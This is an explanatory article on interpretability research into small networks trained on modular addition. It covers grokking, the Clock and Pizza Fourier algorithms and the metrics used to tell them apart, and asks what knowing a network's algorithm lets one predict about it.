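# Predicting modular-addition networks from their Fourier-based algorithms

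## What would it mean to predict a network from its algorithm?

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, and keeping the remainder. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. Hours on a clock face add in the same way with p = 12. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on this task and examined them to work out how they do it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed answer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found that their networks turn each number into positions on a few circles and add by trigonometry. This procedure is now called Clock, and a related one found in later work is called Pizza.

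Few trained networks have been explained as completely as those that perform modular addition. This makes them a good case for asking what someone who knows a network's algorithm can predict about the network that they could not have predicted otherwise.

### The task and the network

The standard set-up comes from Nanda and colleagues. They used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs (a, b). They trained on 30% of these, about 3,830 pairs, and held out the other 8,900 or so.

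The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1, so nothing in the input shows that 6 is next to 5. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied many tasks of this kind and compared the problem to a Sudoku, because the network must fill in the blanks in a partly completed table of sums and can learn about a number only from how it combines with others.

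The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding, which is a lookup table, replaces each symbol with 128 numbers. Four attention heads then work in parallel to carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on a and b. The result goes to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An output matrix converts the 512 neuron values into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer c, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit. These dimensions give the network roughly 226,000 stored numbers, called weights.

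Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how little probability the network puts on the right answer. When the loss is near zero, the network puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes over the training pairs, with weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that keep lowering the loss stay large.

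Networks trained in this way fit the training pairs early but do badly on held-out pairs for a long time before becoming accurate on those too. Power and colleagues called this grokking. In their best-known example, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached close to perfect accuracy on the training pairs in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out pairs hardly moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Nanda and colleagues' addition networks became accurate on held-out pairs after around 10,000 epochs.

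The delay depends on the training settings. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay with 60% or more of the pairs in training, while with 10% or 20% their networks had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Weight decay also matters, though the two groups' results do not fully agree. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Networks trained on some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, did not generalise within the training budget at any share of the data up to 95%.

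Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with no neurons. A trigonometric method of adding cannot cause the delay in linear regression, so explaining how a network adds does not necessarily explain why it took so long to start doing so.

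### What, how, and in which weights

To ask what an algorithm predicts, we first need to define "algorithm". Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, and the order of the items must not affect the total. Whether it adds in decimal or binary is a matter of algorithm, and whether it uses gears or transistors is a matter of implementation.

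The computational description of the network with p = 113 is that it takes a and b and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. An algorithm-level description gives the steps and intermediate quantities, for example that the network represents a and b as angles, combines the angles, and scores each possible answer c by how well it matches the result. A weight-level description depends on the particular values of the network's 226,000 weights.

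These levels constrain one another only loosely. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with identical settings but different random starting weights, and all five used the same trigonometric procedure with different final weights. One network relied on waves of frequency 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, and another on 2, 9, 19 and 31. A wave of frequency k is cos(2πka/p), which goes through k full cycles as a runs from 0 to p − 1.

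Marr's scheme does not help researchers find the middle level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the scheme applies only trivially to a trained network that no one has interpreted yet. One can call the embedding vectors its representations and the full run from input to output its algorithm, but this only renames the weight-level description. An algorithm in the useful sense is a researcher's hypothesis about the weights, and it may be wrong.

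A description of the algorithm may also be coarse or fine. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure. They may well be right, but a description that fits both kinds of network is not enough by itself to predict any property on which they differ.

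### What correct addition already predicts

If a network gives the right answer on all 12,769 pairs, anyone who knows the task can predict every output by doing the modular addition, without looking inside the network. A researcher who has spent months recovering the algorithm can't predict those outputs any better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes one account of novel prediction on which a consequence of a theory counts as novel only if the best rival theory does not have the same consequence. For example, the motion of Mercury's orbit counted in favour of Einstein's theory of relativity because it did not follow in any straightforward way from Newton's mechanics. For a modular-addition network, the rival theory is that the network adds correctly, which is often true of a fully trained network and can be proposed without access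 to the weights. A successful prediction therefore supports a proposed algorithm only if it does not already follow from the network adding correctly.

The baseline leaves much about a network unpredicted, including its confidence. It implies that the right answer has the highest logit, but not which wrong answer comes second or by how much. A trigonometric formula has definite implications for this, some of them surprising. If a network used only frequency 14, its score for an answer would depend on the cosine of 2π · 14 · x/113, where x is the distance from the right answer. At x = 8, the product 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full multiple of 113, and the cosine is 0.998. At x = 1, it is only about 0.71. So the closest competitor to the right answer would be 8 away from it, and an answer off by one would score much lower.

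Errors are a second place to improve on the baseline, since the baseline is wrong exactly where the network is. Some of Nanda and colleagues' networks stopped at around 99.6% accuracy, and "it adds correctly" doesn't identify the pairs they get wrong. Psychologists have long used mistakes as evidence about mental processes, and Ku and colleagues recommend the same for language models. They cite a test in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. The researchers who ran the test had expected the model to do better on answers that are common in ordinary text, whereas "it can count" would not have led anyone to expect a gap between 29 and 30.

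The remaining chances to improve on the baseline, "it adds correctly", concern changes to the network. If someone deletes a neuron or a frequency, the network may no longer add correctly, and the baseline doesn't predict which deletions do harm. During training, the baseline is false for the held-out pairs for the thousands of epochs before the network generalises, and it doesn't predict when that will happen.

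### Three grades of prediction

Researchers in this field use "predict" loosely, for claims made at very different stages of an investigation. It helps to separate these claims by what the researchers had already looked at when they made them.

A *fit after the fact* adjusts a formula to behaviour that the investigator has already observed. Nanda and colleagues approximated their network's logits by a sum of five cosines, one for each frequency in use, and chose the five coefficients by least squares. The sum accounted for 95% of the variance in 113 × 113 × 113 (over 1.4 million) logits. By comparison, if a network added correctly by giving one high score to the right answer and equal low scores to all the others, five cosines would capture only 5/56, or about 9%, of the variance in its logits. The 95% result is still a fit after the fact, because the frequencies came from inspecting this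 network and the coefficients came from the same logits that the formula then matched. The least-squares fit also included the "held-out" pairs, which the researchers had kept out of the network's training but not out of the fit.

A *forecast from finished weights* is a claim about untested behaviour, derived from a trained network's weights and a proposed algorithm. From the matrix that converts neuron values into logits, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network used only ten directions among the 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Removing those ten should therefore ruin the network, and keeping only those ten should not. When they removed them, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. When they kept only those ten, the loss was half the original. The rise in loss is weaker evidence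 than it looks, because the ten directions make up nearly the whole matrix, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. Removing them would wreck the output whether or not the waves do what the algorithm requires.

A *forecast before training* is a claim about the trained network made from its architecture, data, settings or initial weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a trained network's frequencies to its random initial weights. Working out those frequencies from the initial weights, before the first training step, would be such a forecast. These forecasts rely on assumptions about what training does, which can be wrong. For example, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training does not always drive a lone neuron to a single frequency.

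Philosophers have long disputed whether a forecast is better evidence than a fit. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed mainly the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue imaginary. Ronald Giere disagreed, arguing that facts used to build a hypothesis never had a chance to refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws many tickets, notes the share of black ones, and proposes that the urn has about that share. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was taken directly from them.

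The five-cosine fit is somewhat like Howson's urn, because the form of the formula was fixed and only five coefficients could be adjusted to fit more than a million values, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it. But we have good reason to trust the urn's background model of random draws, while the background model for a neural network is in doubt, so forecasts matter more here. When the behaviour was observed matters less than whether it helped to shape the claim. An experiment run years ago can still test a claim that nobody built to fit it.

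### When every input can be checked

Modular addition is also convenient because a laptop can run all 12,769 input pairs through the network. Nanda and colleagues measured held-out performance on every pair they had not used for training, so their accuracy figures have no sampling error. Anyone can likewise check a claim about logits against the full table of 1.4 million. McCracken and colleagues say such problems suit interpretability research partly because their known mathematical structure lets researchers test claims rigorously. With a language model, by contrast, nobody can list the possible inputs, and often nobody can write down the correct output either.

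But being able to test every input also removes the most obvious use for the algorithm, which is to check whether the network adds correctly. Running all 12,769 pairs and counting the mistakes takes less effort than reverse-engineering the weights, and the answer is more certain. An argument from the algorithm to the network's accuracy would have to rely on approximations (95% of the variance in one place, a 0.55% remainder in another) to reach a figure that direct testing gives exactly. Direct testing starts to lose this advantage only with larger input spaces. Adding two five-digit numbers, a task Nanda and colleagues also tried, already involves about ten billion possible pairs.

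Even at p = 113, however, enumeration establishes only the accuracy of one network with its current weights. Knowing that all 12,769 answers are correct does not tell us which would remain correct if the network lost a frequency, or how a network trained from a different random start would perform.

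## How do the Clock and Pizza algorithms add two numbers?

Both algorithms start by turning each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p, and the network stores the point on a circle at that angle, with coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). With p = 113 and k = 14, adding 1 to a moves the point 14/113 of the way around the circle, or about 45 degrees. The 113 numbers are evenly spaced around the circle, but not in numerical order.

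Positions on this circle are easiest to count in units of 1/113 of a turn. The number a is at position 14a, minus any full turns, so 100 is at position 44 and 50 is at position 22. Adding these positions gives 66, which is the position of 37, and 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. This works for every pair because a full turn leads back to the same point, just as adding 113 to a number doesn't change its value modulo 113.

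The embedding supplies these points. At p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions. Nanda and colleagues found sizeable waves at only six of these frequencies in their main network's embedding, and the later layers used five of the six.

The network holds coordinates, and adding coordinates does not add angles. On the circle for k = 14, the number 100 is at 140 degrees, with coordinates (−0.768, 0.640), and 50 is at 70 degrees, with coordinates (0.341, 0.940). Adding the coordinates gives (−0.427, 1.580), which is at 105 degrees, halfway between the two points, but the sum of the angles is 210 degrees. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names two ways to get the sum of the angles. Clock multiplies the coordinates to reach 210 degrees directly, while Pizza adds them and then doubles the resulting angle.

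### Clock: multiplying coordinates

Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of a summed angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100 and 50, the first gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives −0.504. These are the coordinates of the point at 210 degrees, which is position 66.

The network then has to score every possible answer c. It multiplies the two coordinates it has just computed by the coordinates of c and adds the results:

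cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the Clock logit for one frequency. It equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. Scoring is easy for a network because the output matrix can store cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c), which are fixed for each c. The previous step is harder because the network has to multiply two quantities that both change with the input.

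Nanda and colleagues checked for the products in the neurons' values. They compared the values along each of the ten directions that feed the logits with a single wave in a + b. The waves accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance.

### Why one circle is not enough

In principle, one frequency is enough to add correctly, since the right answer always has the highest score. But at any frequency, the two wrong answers next to the right one on the circle score cos(2π/113), so the margin is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. For k = 14, these two wrong answers differ from the right answer by 8, as in the earlier example.

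Summing the scores from several frequencies helps because each frequency has different wrong answers that score nearly as high as the correct one. The scores below use the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main network, weighted equally.

| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer 8 away | Answer 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
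| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from the one 8 away, but frequency 35 puts those two answers on nearly opposite sides of its circle. The highest-scoring wrong answer is the one 16 away, which gets a positive score from four of the five frequencies. Its total is 2.59 and the right answer's is 5, so the margin is now about 2.41.

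The size of the margin matters because a network turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them. To make the right answer 1,000 times as probable as the runner-up, its logit has to be 6.9 higher. A network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 4,500 to get there, whereas one with these five would have to multiply the sum by about 2.9. Weight decay makes large weights costly, which gives training a reason to prefer several frequencies. (The real network did not weight its frequencies equally. The waves that Nanda and colleagues read off the neurons were about one and a half times as large for frequencies 42 and 52 as for the other three.)

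McCracken and colleagues compare combining frequencies to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. One frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. In a Pizza network with p = 59, for example, the neurons for frequency 15 favoured answers about 4 apart, because 59/15 is close to 4. Combining frequencies picks out the one candidate that all the sets share. The researchers found the same pattern in a Clock network, so using several frequencies does not distinguish the two algorithms.

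### Pizza: averaging the points

Zhong and colleagues found Pizza by fixing the transformer's attention, which normally sets how much to draw from a and how much from b, so that both numbers always had the same weight. Before its layer of neurons, such a network can only add the two points. They used p = 59 throughout.

To see what averaging does, write x for w_k a and y for w_k b. Two more identities apply:

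cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

Dividing both by 2 gives the midpoint of the two points:

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × [cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)]

The bracket is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front depends only on the difference between a and b, and its absolute value is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The midpoint is close to the rim when a and b are neighbours on the circle and close to the centre when they are on opposite sides.

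The midpoint's angle is half the one the network needs. Its direction is also ambiguous, because the factor in front can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the other side of the centre. So the midpoints of all pairs with the same remainder lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of the centre. The region closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

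Doubling the angle solves both problems. It turns half the sum into the whole sum, and it brings opposite directions together, since they differ by 180 degrees and twice 180 is a full turn. Absolute values can do the doubling approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and in between they differ by at most about 0.17. So the network can take the absolute value of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate and subtract the absolute value of its vertical one. With t = w_k(a + b)/2, the result is

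|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b))

The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Scoring each c as in Clock then gives the Pizza logit:

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The Pizza logit is the Clock logit multiplied by an extra factor, which comes from averaging the inputs, not from the approximation used for doubling. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of x and y that is unchanged by swapping x and y equals cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y. A network that begins by averaging therefore has this factor in everything it computes from the average, so they identify Pizza by the factor in the logits rather than by any particular circuit.

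The part of the formula that depends on c is less certain. A simpler way to find the right slice is to take the absolute value of the midpoint's projection onto the line for each c. This gives |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × |cos(w_k(a + b − c)/2)|, which also peaks at the right answer but never goes below zero. Zhong and colleagues seldom saw this method in trained networks. To predict the scores of wrong answers, one therefore needs to know how the network finds the slice containing the midpoint, not only that it does.

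Trained networks also double the angle in a more elaborate way than the two-term version above, which can get the direction wrong by about 3 degrees. At p = 59, neighbouring answers on a circle are 6 degrees apart, so an error that size is about enough to make a network with a single circle pick the wrong one. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 neurons served a single circle, and their combined output was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave at the doubled angle with a fixed size and offset. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later explained such combinations as numerical approximations to an integral.

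### Where multiplication and absolute value come from

Clock needs multiplication, whereas Pizza needs absolute values, which the network can easily compute with its rectifiers (ReLUs). Since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), two neurons with opposite incoming weights are enough. This step also preserves the extra factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

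Attention is a natural source of multiplication because an attention head multiplies two things that both depend on the input: how much weight it gives to a position, and the content it copies from there. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's weight on a closely followed a wave at one frequency. In simplified form, it was ½ + α(cos x − cos y) for some constant α, with nearly all the remaining weight on b. If the head copies the sine from each position, its output is

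½(sin x + sin y) + α(cos x − cos y)(sin x − sin y)

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives two terms that each involve only one input, plus −(sin x cos y + cos x sin y), which equals −sin(x + y). So the head has computed the sine of the summed angle, up to a constant, but the later layers have to remove the two single-input terms.

Clock was first described in Nanda and colleagues' main network, but only two of that network's four heads worked like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads copied nearly the same content, and when the weights of one rose, those of the other fell. These variations cancelled, so together the two heads passed on the sum of the two points at all five frequencies. No head computed products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the neurons must have computed them.

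Rectifiers can compute the Clock logit, at least in large numbers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with no attention and one layer of rectifiers can add modulo an odd prime, with an error probability that approaches zero as the layer gets wider. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with independent random offsets. Averaging over the offsets removes the dependence on a − b and leaves a constant times cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is the Clock logit. Pizza's extra factor appears when each neuron uses the same offset for both inputs, as it must if the network has already averaged the two points.

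The rule that networks with attention learn Clock and networks without it learn Pizza therefore cannot be strict. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that the pure Clock representation does not arise naturally in training and that attention serves only as a weak non-linearity. If they are right, Clock is an idealisation of how these networks work inside. The two logit formulas still make different predictions about outputs, and researchers can test those predictions without knowing how the neurons produce the outputs.

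### Points on opposite sides of the circle

A 12-hour clock face shows the main weakness of Pizza. The hours 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint alone is not enough to tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart.

When p is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close. One of the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained with p = 59 used circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. On the circle for k = 17, a = 30 and b = 4 sit at positions 38 and 9, which are 177 degrees apart, so the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| is only about 0.027.

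The factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change the order of the answers on this circle. By the exact formula, 34 still has the highest score. But its margin over the next-highest score falls from an already small 0.0057 to about 0.00015, so almost any imperfection in the weights could give another answer the highest score.

The same two numbers are not close to opposite on the other two circles, where the factors are about 0.53 for k = 3 and 0.34 for k = 44. With equal weights, the right answer still scores highest, at 0.027 + 0.530 + 0.339, or about 0.90. The next-highest answer, which is 20 away from it, scores about 0.82. Each circle has different weak pairs, which are numbers 26 apart (or 33, counting the other way round) for k = 17, 10 apart for k = 3 and 2 apart for k = 44.

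The right answer wins by only 0.07 when the numbers are 26 apart. When a = b, all three factors equal 1, so the right answer scores 3 and the runner-up about 1.94. That margin of 1.06 is about fourteen times as large, though the network may get both sums equally right. Zhong and colleagues and Yip and colleagues both found that trained networks reduce this weakness with smaller waves at twice each key frequency, so their margins may be less uneven.

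Clock has no such weak pairs. Its logits depend only on the sum a + b, so its margin is the same for 30 + 4 as for 17 + 17.

### Predictions that separate the two

Both algorithms add correctly, but the extra factor can show which one a network uses. A Clock network's confidence should be the same for all pairs with the same sum, while a Pizza network's should be highest when a = b and lower when the difference between a and b puts them far apart on its circles.

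The two algorithms also differ in how their logits respond to small changes in the embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to the point for a is the direction in which moving that point would raise the logit fastest. In Pizza, the logit depends only on the average of the two points, so the gradients for a and b are identical. In Clock, differentiating the product formula for a single circle gives a gradient for a at the angle w_k(c − b) and a gradient for b at w_k(c − a). These agree only when a = b. Zhong and colleagues used both the gradients and the dependence on a − b to sort trained networks.

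The table sets out the predictions of the idealised formulas, for one circle.

| Quantity | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right answer when a + b is fixed and a − b varies | Constant | Proportional to \|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)\|, with its maximum at a = b |
| Gradients of a logit with respect to the points for a and b | Different unless a = b | Identical |
| Margin when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle | Same as for any other pair | Close to zero, so the network depends on its other circles |

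## Can one predict which algorithm a network will learn?

A network's logits and gradients can show whether it uses Clock or Pizza, but only after training. A prediction made before training would have to be based on the network's design.

Zhong and colleagues began by training two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, Model A with constant attention and Model B with ordinary attention. Both models placed the numbers on circles, but Model A used the Pizza algorithm, while Model B looked like the Clock networks that Nanda and colleagues had described. To find out whether attention made the difference, the researchers had to classify many networks automatically, so they devised two measures based on how the two formulas differ.

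### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how interchangeably a network treats a and b. For a triple (a, b, c), where c is a possible answer, one computes the gradients of c's logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The cosine similarity of these gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity over many triples. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples for each network; Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

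The Pizza formula implies a score of 100%, and Model A's score is very close to that. Model B matches the Clock formula less closely. In an ideal Clock network, the angle between the two gradients is w_k(a − b), so their similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's score is a third of the way from zero to the Pizza score.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over the 59 possible differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It ranges from 0, if the logit depends only on a − b, as in Pizza, to close to 1, if a − b has no effect.

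Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85, so a − b accounts for at most 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, of the variance in Model B's scores for right answers. In an ideal Clock network, a − b would account for none of the variance.

Zhong and colleagues found that Pizza networks typically scored between 0 and 0.4 on distance irrelevance and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1. They treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of Pizza when it conflicts with gradient symmetricity, and they use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. A network that scores high on both measures therefore counts as neither.

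### Attention rate and width

Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate to get networks between Model A and Model B. Each attention weight is a mixture of the ordinary weight and a constant, and the attention rate is the ordinary weight's share of that mixture. A rate of 1 gives ordinary attention, as in Model B, and a rate of 0 gives constant attention, as in Model A.

They trained one set of one-layer transformers with a width of 128 and attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. In another set, they also varied the width between 32 and 512. The width is the length of the vector that represents each input, and the number of neurons was always four times the width. Each network trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs, and they discarded any that did not reach 100% accuracy on the rest.

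Networks that placed numbers on circles mostly learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. The change came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, and the boundary between the two algorithms was close to a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width.

Zhong and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. In a wider network, the linear layers produce longer vectors and can do more, but an attention head still gives each position a single number as its weight. A wide network therefore needs a higher attention rate before attention matters enough to produce Clock. This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the cause, because changing the width changed the embedding, the attention heads and the number of neurons together.

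The researchers fitted the boundary after training the networks. They sorted the networks by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then used logistic regression to find the line that best separated the resulting groups. They did not report how well a line fitted to some of the runs would classify the others.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests the trend beyond the widths used to draw it. If the boundary kept rising with width, a sufficiently wide transformer might learn Pizza even with ordinary attention, which is an attention rate of 1. The paper reports training transformers with a width of 1,024 at that rate and, "after several tries", obtaining one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, both typical of Pizza. This confirms that ordinary attention does not guarantee Clock, but we can't tell from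 one success in an unstated number of attempts how often the boundary would predict the right algorithm at that width.

The pattern seems to extend beyond one set-up. It also appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced the rectifiers with GeLU, a smoother function, when they gave a and b separate embeddings, and when they added an equals sign to the input.

### Networks that fit neither description

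The boundary applies only to networks with circular embeddings, which most of the networks did not have. To test for circles, Zhong and colleagues took the four largest principal components of the embedding, the directions in which its vectors vary most. They checked how closely each component followed a wave of a single frequency, and counted a network as circular if the average match was at least 99.5%.

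Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers met this standard, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the transformers that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. If a new one-layer transformer's attention rate and width are unknown, the best guess is therefore that its embedding will fail the test for circles. Attention rate and width help to predict the algorithm only for the minority that pass.

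McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks with non-circular shapes also contain circles, and that the other shapes appear when principal components of different frequencies are plotted against each other. In a network that added modulo 91, the first principal component was a wave of frequency 35 and the third was a wave of frequency 8. Plotting these two against each other gives a looping curve, while plotting two components of the same frequency gives a circle.

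That may explain the curves, but not the low percentages. The circularity test examines each component separately, so a component that is a pure wave passes regardless of the other components' frequencies. A network fails only if some of its components are not close to a single wave. Even then, it may use circles, because principal component analysis can blend two frequencies of about equal strength into one component. The percentages therefore don't show how many networks add by a method unrelated to Clock and Pizza.

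Circular networks do not always fit one label either. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks near the boundary use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. The label can also change during training. In a network with ordinary attention, they saw a Pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared.

Zhong and colleagues also trained several networks without attention, including one kind that added the embeddings of a and b before the neurons and another that placed them side by side in a longer vector. The networks that received the embeddings side by side generally scored very high on distance irrelevance, which suggests that a network doesn't need attention to avoid Pizza. However, these networks were also more often non-circular.

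So it may be better to ask whether a network's design lets it treat a and b separately. A network that adds two circular embeddings before any other step cannot avoid the Pizza factor, which one can predict before training. Placing the embeddings side by side removes that constraint. Model A comes close to pure addition, but a skip connection carries the vector for b, though not the one for a, directly to the neurons, which gives it a way around the constraint. Ordinary attention gives a network more freedom, so it is harder to predict from its design which algorithm it will learn.

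### Are Clock and Pizza different algorithms?

McCracken and colleagues think that the two algorithms treated so far as alternatives are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem works when the modulus is a product of numbers that have no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose an unknown answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

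A wave can provide this kind of information. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. The modulus 67 is prime, so no wave of this kind repeats in fewer than 67 numbers. But a wave of frequency 11 completes 66/67 of a cycle every 6 numbers, so numbers 6 apart get nearly the same value. A coset is a set of numbers that all have the same remainder, and McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked by these steps of 6 an approximate coset.

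Suppose a network adds modulo 67 with frequencies 11 and 17, and the right answer is 30. Frequency 11 gives high scores to 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42, which are 6 apart. Frequency 17 gives high scores to numbers 4 apart, including 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 38 and 42. Adding the scores eliminates 24 and 26, which score high on only one frequency. But 18 and 42 are on both lists, and under the Clock formula they each score 1.94, against 2 for the right answer. Two remainders were enough to determine the answer in the exact theorem, but the network needs more than two frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the others.

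This account is compatible with the distinction between Clock and Pizza, because those describe what a network does with a single frequency, while the approximate theorem describes how it combines several. McCracken and colleagues make a similar point using breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of connected points. Programmers can write this algorithm with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look very different.

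Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention do essentially the same thing, even within one frequency. This stronger claim does conflict with the original distinction.

They start by modelling the input to each first-layer neuron, before the rectifier, as a wave in a plus a wave in b, with the same frequency but possibly different offsets. If every neuron has equal offsets for a and b, two coordinates are enough to describe the inputs to all neurons of that frequency. The points for all pairs (a, b) then fill a disc and are, up to scaling, the midpoints from Pizza. If the offsets are independent, the description needs four coordinates, and the points lie on a torus (the surface of a ring). Neither case matches a pure Clock network, which would supply the layer with a single point on a circle at the summed angle.

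Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the same Models A and B that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in each model, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those coordinates, the points formed a disc in both models. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close, even in Model B.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, networks that add the embeddings, and networks that place them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. This pair has a = b if the neuron's offsets are equal. The two kinds of transformer gave similar distributions, both concentrated near a = b. They differed by about 0.03 on a statistical measure that is zero for identical distributions. The networks with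 side-by-side embeddings differed from the two kinds of transformer by 0.17 and 0.20.

This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but it doesn't show that the outputs are. Model B's first layer contains a disc, yet its gradient symmetricity is 33%, compared with 99% for Model A. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed both of Zhong and colleagues' measures for their own networks, using every triple (a, b, c) instead of a sample. The two kinds of transformer overlapped on both measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are very close on all the measures, but their figures for gradient symmetricity don't support this. The two distributions differed by about 0.77 on gradient symmetricity, compared with 0.21 on distance irrelevance.

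Their training settings were also different. They trained on 90% of the pairs, with much smaller batches and far weaker weight decay, and used a different learning rate for each of the two kinds of transformer. The overlap they found therefore does not directly contradict the boundary that Zhong and colleagues drew.

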